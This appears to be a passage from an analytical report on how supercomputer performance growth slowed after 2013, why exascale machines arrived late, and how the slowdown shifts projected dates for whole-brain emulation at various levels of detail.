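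A large enough increase in spending could restore the earlier growth rate for a while. If efficiency keeps improving by 30% a year, power use would have to grow by about 47% a year, or tenfold every six years. Starting from LineShine's 42 megawatts, the fastest machine would use about 420 megawatts in 2032 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2038. AI companies have already shown that 420 megawatts is feasible, since Colossus 2 uses three times as much. No public laboratory has announced anything similar, and the United States has no long-term plan for scientific supercomputing, according to *High performance computing at a crossroads* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025).

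Dongarra and colleagues want a national programme to cut the energy needed for a validated scientific result to about a hundredth of what leading AI data centres would use. That would equal a hundredfold increase in speed, or more than 13 years of growth at the rate since 2013. But it would be a one-time gain that wouldn't speed up later growth, and much of it would come from better algorithms, which LINPACK doesn't measure.

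Growth could slow further. Speed per socket kept rising after 2008 only because transistors kept shrinking. Strohmaier expected growth to drop again when the shrinking ends, this time reaching the top of the list without a delay. For publicly funded supercomputers, the growth rate since 2013 is therefore a better basis for projections than the earlier rate, though it may still be optimistic.

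## Why did exascale machines arrive later than planned?

In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass one exaflops. The US Department of Energy had originally aimed for 2018, and the old trend, extended from Roadrunner, projected one exaflops in mid-2019. The main reason for the delay was electricity. With the technology of 2010, an exaflops machine would have needed at least hundreds of megawatts, and the laboratories were planning for about 20. Late funding and trouble with Intel's chips added to the delay.

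### The 2008 DARPA study

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame what it would take to build, by 2015, a computer a thousand times as fast as the coming petaflops machines. DARPA limited the design to 500 racks of equipment and 20 megawatts for the computer itself. Kogge's panel reported in 2008, and Richards and Campbell (2010) reprinted the full report in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*.

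The 2015 date was more a challenge than a forecast. Kogge (2011) pointed out in *The Tops in Flops* that it allowed half the time the last thousandfold increase had taken. It was also four years ahead of the old trend, so missing it is only weak evidence that the trend had failed. The panel's reasons for thinking the date was out of reach are more informative.

At 10^18 operations per second, every picojoule (10^-12 joules) spent on an operation adds one megawatt. A 20-megawatt budget therefore allows 20 picojoules per operation, including everything the machine does to support it. According to Kogge, the arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 at the time. The panel tried three designs:

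- Ordinary high-performance processors, improving at the pace the chip industry expected. Held to 20 megawatts, such a machine would peak at somewhere between 1 and 20 petaflops in 2015.
- Small, slow processors packed closely together, as in IBM's Blue Gene machines. This came nearer, but did not reach an exaflops until after 2020.
- A new design from scratch, mostly by Bill Dally, then at Stanford, with about 166 million simple cores. It reached a theoretical peak of one exaflops but needed 583 racks and 67.7 megawatts.

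In Dally's design, one multiply-add took 10.6 picojoules. Registers, instructions and the nearest memory raised that to 23.3 picojoules, so the cores alone would have used 23 megawatts. Larger on-chip memories, leakage, memory chips and the network brought the total to 67.7 megawatts. Kogge wrote that even this was optimistic, because real programs fetch data from distant memory more often than the panel had assumed. A later study estimated the power at closer to 500 megawatts.

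The panel was right about 2015 but too pessimistic about ordinary designs. Tianhe-2, helped by accelerators, reached 34 petaflops on 17.8 megawatts in 2013. In 2011, Kogge also thought that a practical exaflops machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future, but Frontier arrived eleven years later. Kogge (2009) was closer, predicting "at best 2020ish" for evolutionary progress.

Energy was the most serious of four obstacles that the panel named. The others were:

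- Memory. At the expected one gigabyte per chip, each petabyte would take a million chips. Dally's design had only 3.6 petabytes, or about 0.004 bytes for each operation per second, against a traditional ideal of one byte. That is slightly less than the 4 petabytes Modha's team later estimated for a human-scale brain simulation.
- Concurrency, the number of operations in progress at once. Because clock speeds had stopped rising, a program would have to supply about a billion operations on every tick.
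- Resilience, the ability to keep working when parts fail. Dally's design had about 223,000 processor chips. Even if each ran for a million hours between failures, one would fail somewhere in the machine every few hours.

The concurrency estimate was accurate. LineShine's LINPACK speed divided by its clock speed is 1.4 billion operations per clock cycle. The Exascale Computing Project (2016), the US programme that prepared for these machines, used a breakdown by Shekhar Borkar of Intel to show how much growth had shifted from faster transistors to more parallelism. Going from teraflops to petaflops took an 8-fold increase in transistor speed and a 128-fold increase in parallelism. For petaflops to exaflops, Borkar expected transistor speed to increase only 1.5-fold and parallelism 670-fold.

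### Why moving data costs more energy than arithmetic

Sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire, and the energy this takes depends on capacitance and voltage, as it does for switching a transistor. A transistor's capacitance falls as it shrinks, but a wire's depends mostly on its length, and the distance across a chip or circuit board stays about the same from one generation to the next. The energy needed for arithmetic therefore falls much faster than the energy needed for communication.

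The panel's estimates show the difference. The last line is for ordinary memory chips from 2008, and the others are for chips the panel expected in 2013.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 64-bit multiply-add | 10.6 |
| Moving a 64-bit number one millimetre across a chip, at full voltage | 6.9 |
| Moving a 64-bit number to another chip | 128 |
| Reading a 64-bit number from a memory chip | 3,840 |

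Moving a number 1.5 millimetres takes as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. An ordinary operation uses two numbers and produces one, and if all three had to travel to or from memory, moving them would use about a thousand times as much energy as the operation itself.

In *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated that fetching one number from memory for every operation would take 1.3 gigawatts at exascale with the hardware of the time, and 320 megawatts with the hardware expected in 2020. According to insideHPC's *DOE Report* (2013), the Department of Energy told Congress in June 2013 that fetching two numbers already took 10 times as much energy as the operation on them, and that by 2020 it might take 50 times as much.

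The usual solution is to fetch a number once and use it many times. Dally's design could fetch one number from the attached memory chips for every 50 operations, and one from elsewhere in the machine for every 164. These rates are enough for LINPACK, which works on large blocks of a matrix and reuses each entry many times, but not for many scientific programs. On HPCG, the benchmark with heavier data traffic, Frontier runs at 14 petaflops, 1% of its LINPACK speed.

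So supercomputer builders reached an exaflops without solving the memory problem, which probably matters for brain models. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed ten operations for each update of a connection at level 4. If the machine has to fetch the connection's strength from memory for each update, it makes one fetch every ten operations, five times as often as Dally's design could support.

### How the official dates moved

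The earliest plans were close to the old trend. In 2010 the Department of Energy's *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale* scheduled machines of about 200 petaflops for 2015 and exascale machines for 2018. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, from the same year, listed the conditions as a machine cost below $200 million, power use below 20 megawatts, and delivery in 2018.

By June 2013 the Department of Energy was telling Congress that it could have a viable machine by 2022 for at least $1 billion to $1.4 billion, as insideHPC reported. That sum covers development, so it isn't directly comparable with the $200 million. In September, *DOE Exascale Initiative* (Kusnezov, Binkley and colleagues, 2013) still referred to "the 2020 timeframe". In November 2014 the department set the goal at 2023 (Department of Energy, 2014), five years later than the date given in 2010.

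Some of this delay was deliberate. JASON thought an exaflops of peak performance was feasible within 6 to 10 years on 20 megawatts, which turned out to be a good forecast. But it expected such a machine to have too little memory for many of the department's programs, and didn't think missing the 2020 target would do great harm to national security. It recommended first building smaller, better balanced machines that used 5 megawatts or less. The 2014 plan moved in that direction by defining its goal as a hundredfold increase in sustained performance instead of a LINPACK score.

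Planners then brought the dates forward again, cutting a ten-year programme to seven years and asking for a first machine, with a novel design, in 2021 (Exascale Computing Project slides, 2018). That machine was Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

In 2015 Intel won a contract to deliver Aurora in 2018 as a machine of about 180 petaflops, built from a many-core processor called Knights Hill. Intel cancelled the processor in 2017, and the department moved Aurora to 2021 and raised its target to an exaflops. The new design relied on an Intel graphics chip, Ponte Vecchio, which was late because of manufacturing problems at Intel. Workers installed the last of the computing hardware in June 2023. Aurora entered the TOP500 that November at 585 petaflops, with only part of the machine running, and passed one exaflops in May 2024.

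Oak Ridge finished Frontier before Argonne finished Aurora, although it started later. According to the Department of Energy (2019), Argonne signed its contract for the new Aurora in the summer of 2018, while Oak Ridge submitted the Frontier contract for approval in March 2019. Frontier used AMD chips, which arrived roughly on time. If Aurora had kept to its schedule, the first listed exascale machine might have appeared in 2021, so Intel's problems explain perhaps one of the three years by which exascale missed the old trend.

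### Horst Simon's bet

In May 2013 Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the TOP500, gave two talks on why exascale would not come by 2020. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, he said it was wrong to extend the straight line on the TOP500 chart for another 10 or 12 years. He had bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, $2,000 or €2,000 that the list's top machine would not exceed one exaflops by November 2019.

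Simon co-wrote "The Cat is Out of the Bag", the 2009 paper whose team had used the straight-line method to project a human-scale brain simulation for 2019. Four years later he was betting that the computer it needed would not arrive on time. He still told TOP500 that a real-time simulation would take 1 to 10 exaflops and 4 petabytes of memory. These are nearly the 2009 paper's figures, so they don't count as independent support for its estimate.

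Simon won the bet by a wide margin. The fastest machine on the November 2019 list, Summit, ran at about a seventh of an exaflops, and according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, all 500 machines together reached 1.66 exaflops.

His reasons were less accurate than his date. Titan, then the record holder, needed about half a megawatt per petaflops, but he said the most efficient machines needed one to two megawatts. The efficiency of record holders rose about 27-fold between Tianhe-2 in 2013 and Frontier in 2022, although he had said "There is no more magic" and regarded the previous gain in efficiency as a one-time effect of switching to accelerators and simpler cores.

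Simon also worried that a LINPACK run at exascale would take five or six days. A five-day run at one exaflops would solve about 87 million equations, and the coefficients alone would fill 60 petabytes. Exascale machines have had far less memory than that, a shortage Simon also predicted, so their runs are much shorter.

Others predicted the date well with less pessimistic arguments. In *DOE documents challenges in reaching the level of exascale computing* (2014), Jack Dongarra said that the United States would probably reach exascale around 2022.

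### The machines that arrived

Frontier ran LINPACK at 1.102 exaflops in May 2022 and drew 21.1 megawatts, about 5% over the limit DARPA set in 2007. The whole machine used 19 picojoules per operation, less than Dally's design needed for the cores alone, although Frontier's chips came from a much later generation.

Four more exascale machines have since joined the list. This table's speed and power figures are from the June 2026 list, and the last column is speed divided by power.

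| Machine | Passed one exaflops | LINPACK speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | May 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora, Argonne | May 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |

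Aurora's score is still the 1.012 exaflops that TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind* called preliminary. That is 51% of its theoretical peak, while JUPITER's score is 82% of its own. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* announced JUPITER's result of exactly 1.000 exaflops. JUPITER is at Lippert's own centre and reached that speed six years after he lost the bet. It is the only one of the five machines to stay within 20 megawatts.

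The wait for exascale machines may have slowed growth in the rest of the TOP500 list. The Next Platform suggested in 2019 that universities, companies and smaller countries were delaying purchases until they saw how the first exascale designs performed. TOP500 (2020) reported what was then the smallest number of new machines since 1993, and the list's total performance had grown by only 9% in six months. But aggregate growth since 2013 has been steady enough that any such delay must have been short.

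Supercomputers took 11 years to go from one teraflops (ASCI Red, 1997) to one petaflops (Roadrunner, 2008), and another 14 years to reach one exaflops (Frontier, 2022). Each tenfold increase took an average of 3.7 years before 2008 and 4.6 years after. If the unlisted Chinese machine OceanLight really ran at 1.05 exaflops in March 2021, the second thousandfold increase took just under 13 years.

The delay was only three years because the fastest machines did not slow down until 2013, when more than a third of the time between petascale and exascale had already passed. At the pace of the nine years from Tianhe-2 to Frontier, a thousandfold increase would take about 18 years.

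### When might a machine reach 10^21 FLOPS?

The next thousandfold step is zettascale, 10^21 FLOPS, which is 455 times LineShine's speed. No laboratory has ordered a zettascale machine for 64-bit arithmetic. Discovery, the larger of AMD's two machines for the Department of Energy, is due at Oak Ridge in 2028. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, plans to replace it with FugakuNEXT around 2030. RIKEN has described FugakuNEXT as zettascale, but for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

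If 8-bit operations count, zettascale has already arrived, because Colossus 2 has a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 of them per second. A forecast for zettascale is therefore ambiguous unless it states the precision.

Three published forecasts give dates for zettascale supercomputers in the traditional sense. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2021 that Intel was aiming for 2027. *Moving from Exascale to Zettascale Computing* (2018), by Liao and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, suggested 2035 for a machine that would draw 100 megawatts. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, also arrived at about 2035 in a 2023 talk. She assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 2.2 years, and even then the machine would need roughly 500 megawatts.

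Intel's date is no longer credible, because meeting it would require a 455-fold increase in about a year, and Intel's own exascale machine was late. Meeting the 2035 date would require a tenfold increase every 3.4 years from June 2026, which is slightly faster than the old trend and twice as fast as growth since 2013.

Power demand makes it even harder to build a 10^21 FLOPS machine by 2035. At 50 gigaflops per watt, about LineShine's level, the machine would draw 20 gigawatts. At 73 gigaflops per watt, the efficiency of KAIROS, which ranked as the most efficient machine in the June 2026 TOP500, it would draw 13.7 gigawatts. The 13.7-gigawatt estimate is optimistic, because KAIROS is a small machine of 3 petaflops and efficiency tends to fall slightly with size. For comparison, Colossus 2 uses about 1.2 gigawatts for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the zettascale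 machine would cost $12 billion to $17.5 billion a year.

A zettascale machine running on Liao and colleagues' figure of 100 megawatts would need to deliver 10,000 gigaflops per watt, 164 times El Capitan's efficiency. To reach that by mid-2035, efficiency would have to improve by about 76% a year, faster than even ideal Dennard scaling would allow. With Su's figure of 500 megawatts, the machine would need at least 2,000 gigaflops per watt, an improvement of nearly 50% a year over the same period.

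Recent progress has fallen far short of that. LineShine does no more 64-bit arithmetic per watt than Frontier did in 2022. This comparison is a little unfair, since LineShine has no accelerators, but El Capitan does only 17% more per watt than Frontier did at its debut. Nearly all of the improvement in record holders' efficiency since 2013 came before 2022, and chip designers have since put most of their effort into lower-precision arithmetic.

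The list total has grown tenfold every 6.8 years since 2013. Extending that growth from LineShine gives a date of about 2044, which seems more plausible than 2035 but also depends on efficiency. Even if a public laboratory could get as much power as Colossus 2, it would need about 800 gigaflops per watt, 13 times El Capitan's efficiency. Reaching that would take about ten years if efficiency improved by 30% a year, the average since 2008, but more than sixty at about 4% a year, the rate from Frontier to El Capitan.

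## How many years does slower growth add to the projected dates?

If growth continues at the rate since 2013, the leading supercomputer will be fast enough for a level 5 brain model in about 2053 and for level 6 in about 2074. On the old trend, it would have been fast enough in 2034 and 2045. Slower growth therefore adds about 18 years at level 5 and 29 at level 6. The first exaflops machine, which is fast enough for level 4, has already arrived, about three years behind the old trend. All these dates assume that the model runs in real time on the world's fastest listed supercomputer and that a brain project can still afford such a machine.

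### The delay formula

The old trend starts from Roadrunner, at 1.026 petaflops in June 2008, and has a decade time of 3.7 years. For a model that needs R FLOPS, it gives

old date = 2008.5 + 3.7 × log₁₀(R / (1.026 × 10^15))

The revised date starts from LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, and leaves the decade time D open:

revised date = 2026.5 + D × log₁₀(R / (2.198 × 10^18))

Subtracting the old date from the revised one gives the delay in years:

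delay = 5.7 + (D − 3.7) × log₁₀(R / (2.198 × 10^18))

The 5.7-year delay has already occurred. On the old trend, a machine as fast as LineShine would have arrived in late 2020, 12.3 years after Roadrunner, but it took 18 years. Extending the old trend to June 2026 gives 75 exaflops, 34 times what LineShine achieves.

The rest of the formula calculates the lag still to come by multiplying the number of tenfold increases still needed by the extra years each one now takes. Level 5 needs 10^22 FLOPS, which is 3.66 tenfold increases beyond LineShine. If each takes 7.2 years instead of 3.7, they add 12.8 years, bringing the total delay to 18.5 years.

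The formula only works for requirements above LineShine's speed. For anything lower, the delay is a matter of record.

### How the lag built up

Some past estimates of the brain's computing needs are low enough that supercomputers have already reached them, so they show how the lag grew. Sandberg and Bostrom list Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 FLOPS and Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 operations per second. The table compares the year the old trend would have reached each speed with the year a listed machine did.

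| Speed | Old trend | Listed record | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 petaflops (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2013.3 | Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 0.2 |
| 100 petaflops (Bostrom, 1998) | 2015.9 | Summit, June 2018 | 2.6 |
| 1 exaflops (level 4) | 2019.6 | Frontier, May 2022 | 2.9 |
| 2 exaflops | 2020.7 | LineShine, June 2026 | 5.8 |

The lag hardly changed between Summit and Frontier, when the American exascale programme was paying for much larger machines, and then doubled in the four years after Frontier. Every list without a new record adds half a year to the lag. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November, so the lag has grown since June and is now about six years.

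The list total gives almost the same answer. If it had kept growing tenfold every 3.8 years after November 2013, it would have reached 19.57 exaflops in early 2021. ServerNews gives that figure for November 2026, a lag of 5.8 years. The agreement is reassuring because the total depends much less than the record does on when a single laboratory switches on a machine.

### Revised dates for each level

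The table gives the revised dates for three values of D, with the years of delay in brackets. The first value applies if the old growth rate returns immediately. The second is the average from Roadrunner to LineShine, and the third is the record's rate since Tianhe-2.

| Emulation level | FLOPS required | Old trend | D = 3.7 (old rate returns) | D = 5.4 (2008 to 2026) | D = 7.2 (since 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
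| 4 | 10^18 | mid-2019 | 2022 (3), observed | 2022 (3), observed | 2022 (3), observed |
| 5 | 10^22 | 2034 | 2040 (6) | 2046 (12) | 2053 (18) |
| 6 | 10^25 | 2045 | 2051 (6) | 2062 (17) | 2074 (29) |
| 7 | 10^26 | 2049 | 2055 (6) | 2068 (19) | 2082 (32) |
| 8 | 10^27 | 2053 | 2059 (6) | 2073 (20) | 2089 (36) |

(The delays come from unrounded dates, so some differ by a year from the gap between the dates shown.)

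The old-trend dates are up to a year later than those printed in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom counted from the start of 2008 and dropped fractions of a year, while the formula here starts from the June list on which Roadrunner appeared. Subtracting the printed years from the revised ones therefore gives delays that are slightly too long.

If growth stays slow, more detailed models are delayed longer. At D = 7.2, each calendar year adds about six months to the lag, and more detailed models need more years of growth. If growth returned to its old rate, the lag would stop growing but wouldn't shrink, so every level of detail would be reached about six years late. Recovering those six years would require faster growth than the old rate.

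Most of the delay at the higher levels is therefore a forecast. Only 5.7 of the 18.5 years of delay at level 5 have already passed, and only 5.7 of the 29 years at level 6. The column for D = 7.2 seems the best guide for publicly funded machines. Using the list total's D of 6.8 years instead gives 2051 for level 5 and 2072 for level 6, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

Growth could also be slower than any of these rates, so a tenfold increase every 7.2 years isn't a worst case. From Frontier's debut to LineShine's, the record only doubled, which is equivalent to a tenfold increase every 13.6 years. At that rate, the leading machine would reach level 5 in about 2076 and level 6 in about 2117. But four years is too short a period to extrapolate from, and a similar calculation during Tianhe-2's long stay at the top would have greatly underestimated growth in the years that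 followed.

The roadmap concluded that a level 5 emulation should be possible before mid-century, but supercomputers could now narrowly miss that date. The leading machine would reach 10^22 FLOPS by the start of 2050 only if its speed grew tenfold every 6.4 years, or about 43% a year. The record speed has grown by about 38% a year since 2013.

### Memory

The roadmap gave separate dates for memory, and memory capacity has kept pace with its projections better than speed has. It estimated that level 4 would need 8 petabytes and level 5 would need 10. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine as having 22,680 nodes, each with 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 64 gigabytes of faster memory. The total is 13 petabytes, which is enough for level 5, although the machine is 4,550 times too slow.

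Level 6 needs an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of memory, about 77 times as much as LineShine has. Memory would delay level 6 beyond 2074 only if capacity took more than 25 years to grow tenfold.

Memory speed could be a bigger obstacle. A level 5 model has 10^16 state variables of one byte each and updates them 10,000 times a second. Reading each variable once per update means moving 10^20 bytes a second. LineShine's fast memory can supply about 1.8 × 10^17, which is about 550 times too little. To close that gap by 2053, memory speed would have to grow tenfold every 9.6 years. It has been growing more slowly than arithmetic speed. LineShine can read about 0.07 bytes for each operation at its peak speed, about half of Summit's 0.13. A program could reduce the traffic by keeping data close to the processors for several updates, but otherwise the level 5 date might depend on memory speed instead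 of FLOPS.

### Errors in the requirement now cost more

A tenfold error in the estimated computing requirement shifts the projected date by 7.2 years at the growth rate since 2013, compared with 3.7 years on the old trend. The dates are therefore about twice as sensitive to the requirement, which nobody knows well.

Published estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by far more than a factor of ten. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard put it at 10^23 FLOPS, reasoning that individual protein molecules might act as computing elements. Sandberg and Bostrom class this estimate as level 8, for which their own figure is 10^27. On the old trend, the projected dates for these two figures are 2038 and 2053, 15 years apart. On the slower trend, they are 2060 and 2089, 29 years apart.

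Slower growth also lengthens the delay caused by the gap between a computer's benchmark speed and its speed on a brain model. The human-scale spiking model that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine reached only about 1% of the machine's LINPACK score. The roadmap compared its requirements with LINPACK scores as if a brain model could run at full benchmark speed. If 1% is typical, each requirement needs a LINPACK score a hundred times higher, which would have added 7 years to the old dates but adds 14 to the revised ones. Level 4 would then come within reach in about 2038 instead of 2022.

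This correction doesn't apply to every estimate. Modha's team at IBM scaled up from the full speed of a machine that had run their model, so their exaflops figure already includes much of the inefficiency.

When growth is slower, reducing the computation an emulation needs brings the date forward by more years. At the slower rate, an algorithm that does the same work with a tenth of the operations brings it forward by about 7 years, and so does accepting a model that runs at a tenth of real time. A level 5 model running a hundred times slower than real time could start in about 2038, four years after the date originally projected for full speed. It would take more than three months to simulate one day, which might be tolerable for a first demonstration but not for most other uses.

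### The gap between a mouse and a human

The wait between an animal model and a human one grows in proportion to the decade time.

| Animal | Synapses, share of human | Years before human, D = 3.7 | D = 5.4 | D = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Cat | 3% | 5.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11.1 | 16.2 | 21.6 |

A level 5 emulation of a mouse brain needs 10^19 FLOPS, only 4.5 times LineShine's speed. At D = 7.2, the leading machine reaches that speed in about 2031, eight years later than under the old trend. The date for a human brain emulation is 18 years later, so the gap between the two dates nearly doubles, from 11 years to almost 22.

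Sandberg pointed out in 2014 that if computing power is the last thing to arrive, there should be plenty of warning, because researchers will have working models of small animals before they can scale them up to a human. Slower growth lengthens that warning, and would also give researchers more time to find out which level of detail is enough before anyone builds a computer for a human emulation.

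### AI clusters and lower precision

The dates are very different if the computer is an AI cluster and the model can use 8-bit arithmetic. The starting point is then Colossus 2, with a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 operations a second in late November 2026. At the two growth rates measured for AI clusters, a factor of 2.5 a year and a doubling every seven months, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 and 1.9 years respectively.

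| Emulation level | Old trend, 64-bit LINPACK | AI clusters, 8-bit peak, D = 2.5 | AI clusters, 8-bit peak, D = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2034 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 6 | 2045 | 2036 | 2034 |
| 7 | 2049 | 2038 | 2036 |
| 8 | 2053 | 2041 | 2038 |

On these figures the projected dates move earlier, and level 5 comes six years ahead of the old trend. Only the level 5 date looks believable for hardware, because level 5 needs just 3.4 times the capacity of Colossus 2, while level 6 needs about 3,400 times as much. If energy efficiency improved by 30% a year, as it has for record-holding supercomputers since 2008, a level 6 cluster in 2036 would use more than 300 times as much power as Colossus 2, or over 400 gigawatts. If hardware costs kept rising at the rate in Pilz and colleagues' data, it would also cost about 300 times as much. Growth would almost certainly slow before then.

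The comparison also assumes that 8-bit operations are precise enough. The roadmap doesn't specify a precision for its FLOPS. Its memory estimates allow one byte for each state variable at levels 5 to 9, but storing a value in 8 bits is easier than updating it in 8 bits. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. Suppose a quantity takes a tenth of a second to move across its whole range. At 10,000 updates a second, it changes by a thousandth of the range each time, and plain 8-bit arithmetic would round that change to zero, so the quantity would never move. Programmers can get round this, for example by doing the additions at higher precision, but then the 8-bit peak overstates the useful speed.

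A mixture of precisions is perhaps more realistic. In TOP500's June 2026 results, El Capitan's mixed-precision score is 7.6 times LineShine's ordinary score. Starting from that mixed-precision score, with D = 7.2, makes each revised date about six years earlier, which gives 2046 or 2047 for level 5 and 2068 for level 6.

The growth rate matters more than the starting point here too. If El Capitan's mixed-precision score grew from June 2026 by a factor of 1.9 a year, the growth rate of 16-bit performance for public AI supercomputers, it would reach level 5 in 2036 and level 6 in 2047, only about two years later than the old trend. So someone who thinks brain models can run mostly at low precision, and that public machines will keep improving at that rate, has little reason to move the old dates. AI clusters are much less useful for a model that needs 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

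### Comparison with the commodity-computer dates

The revised dates stay inside the roadmap's range, which runs from its optimistic supercomputer dates to its cautious commodity ones.

| Emulation level | Roadmap, supercomputers | Revised, D = 7.2 | Roadmap, commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2033 | 2053 | 2068 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2074 | 2087 |
| 7 | 2048 | 2082 | 2093 |
| 8 | 2052 | 2089 | 2100 |

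At level 5 the revised date is a little past the middle of the range, and by level 8 it is more than three-quarters of the way to the cautious end. It shifts because record-holding machines now improve more slowly than the roadmap expected of ordinary computers, which it assumed would take 6.4 years to improve tenfold. The revised dates are still earlier than the commodity dates up to about 10^40 FLOPS, because LineShine starts so far ahead of a million dollars' worth of ordinary computing. That point lies between levels 9 and 10. Level 10, which tracks single molecules, has a revised date of 2204, compared with 2201 in the commodity column.

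The slowdown undermines the optimistic column of the 2008 roadmap but not its range, which already allowed for growth about this slow.

However, the two columns assume very different budgets. A million dollars bought about 1% of Roadrunner. If it still bought 1% of a record-holding machine, a million-dollar supercomputer would reach level 5 in 2067 and level 6 in 2089, within two years of the commodity dates. On equal budgets, supercomputers may therefore have lost nearly all of the advantage behind the optimistic dates.

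### The Human Brain Project's exascale machine

The same method works for the European plans. Scaling up Markram's 2006 model to a whole human brain requires about 200 exaflops, which supercomputers would reach in 2028 on the old trend. The revised date is 2034 if the old rate returns, 2037 at D = 5.4 and about 2041 at D = 7.2. The last date is 12 or 13 years late, a shorter delay than for level 5 in the roadmap, because 200 exaflops is only two tenfold increases beyond LineShine.

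Europe's first exascale computer, JUPITER, arrived in November 2025, more than five years after the Human Brain Project had expected one. If the project's successors had to rely on European machines, and the speed of those machines grew at the same rate as the record, 200 exaflops would arrive in about 2042. Markram's 2009 forecast of ten years would then have been more than twenty years too early on hardware alone. On the old trend it would have been about nine years too early, so the slowdown accounts for a little over half of the error.

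### Published re-estimates

Nobody seems to have published the roadmap's table again with newer supercomputer data, but several later forecasts cover similar ground.

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) is the closest in method. It draws on trends in supercomputers, the mapping of cell types and connections, and large-scale recordings of brain activity. Igarashi estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044, with a human brain "likely later than 2044". The mouse date is close to the 2031 that the delay formula gives for level 5. This is only modest support, because Igarashi's dates depend on biological data as well as computers, and a cellular-level simulation could be less detailed than level 5. Still, Igarashi puts about ten years between a mouse and a small monkey, nearly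 as long as the roadmap allowed between a mouse and a human.

An earlier projection had already moved the level 4 date. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) describes a simulation of more than a third of the human cortex on Japan's K computer. It estimates that simulating the full cortex and cerebellum together would take over four times the computing resources, and projects that the exascale machines of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking models of the whole brain. The hardware date was sensible, since the exascale machine Frontier arrived in 2022, but the projection looked only a few years ahead.

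Sandberg's 2014 model shows how much a long-range forecast depends on the assumed growth of computing. In its main version, the median date for emulation is 2064, with a quarter of the successful scenarios before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 is only 2.4%, so Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, had moved well away from its optimistic column within six years. The revised dates for levels 5 and 6 fall inside the middle half of his distribution, but this is partly a coincidence, because his scenarios assume smaller budgets and also depend on progress in scanning and neuroscience.

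In a fifth of the main version's scenarios, computing per dollar levels off too early for the hardware ever to become good enough. Sandberg also tried replacing the main version's S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, which has no limit. That change alone delayed the median by 51 years, to 2115, which is more than any delay in the main table of revised dates. The median came later because the exponential followed the slower long-run trend, while the S-shaped curve reflected the faster growth after 2000.

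Neuroscientists give even later dates. The median respondent to *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey of neuroscientists, thought there was an even chance that someone would have emulated a roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human by 2075. The human dates are rough, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Even so, the even-chance dates for a mouse and a human are 60 years apart, and slower computer growth explains only about 22 of those years, so most respondents presumably had obstacles other than computing power in mind.

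## What have brain simulations done on the machines that were built?

No computer has run a human-scale brain simulation in real time. Frontier reached 10^18 FLOPS, the roadmap's requirement for level 4 (spiking neurons), in 2022. But the fastest published simulation with as many neurons as a human brain takes 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Such simulations do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so a computer's LINPACK score greatly overstates how well it can run them.

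### The largest simulations

The table lists the main large simulations since 2012. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 means real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Spiking neurons | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
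| RIKEN and Jülich, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Spiking neurons | K computer | about 2,400 |
| Cortical sheet, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Spiking neurons | K computer | 322 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | about 6 trillion | Spiking neurons | K computer | 416 |
| Fudan University, 2023–24 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking neurons | 14,012 graphics cards | 65 to 119 |
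| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments per neuron | Fugaku | about 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking neurons | LineShine | not published |

The figures for Compass, the cortical sheet and the cerebellum come from a survey by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*. Every model except the mouse cortex is roughly level 4. Models at that level usually use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises or falls with incoming spikes and leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold.

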